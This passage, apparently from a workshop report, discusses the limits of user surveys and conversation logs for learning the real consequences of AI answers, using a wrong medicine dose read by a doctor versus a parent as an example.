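Asking users can reveal more, but one workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. An AI system may also change how users think or work without their noticing it or mentioning it in a conversation.

The same answer can also have different consequences for different people. If a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine, a doctor might notice the mistake, while a parent might give that dose to a child. The host's record of the question and answer could be identical in both cases. To find out what happened next, someone would have to ask the doctor and the parent.
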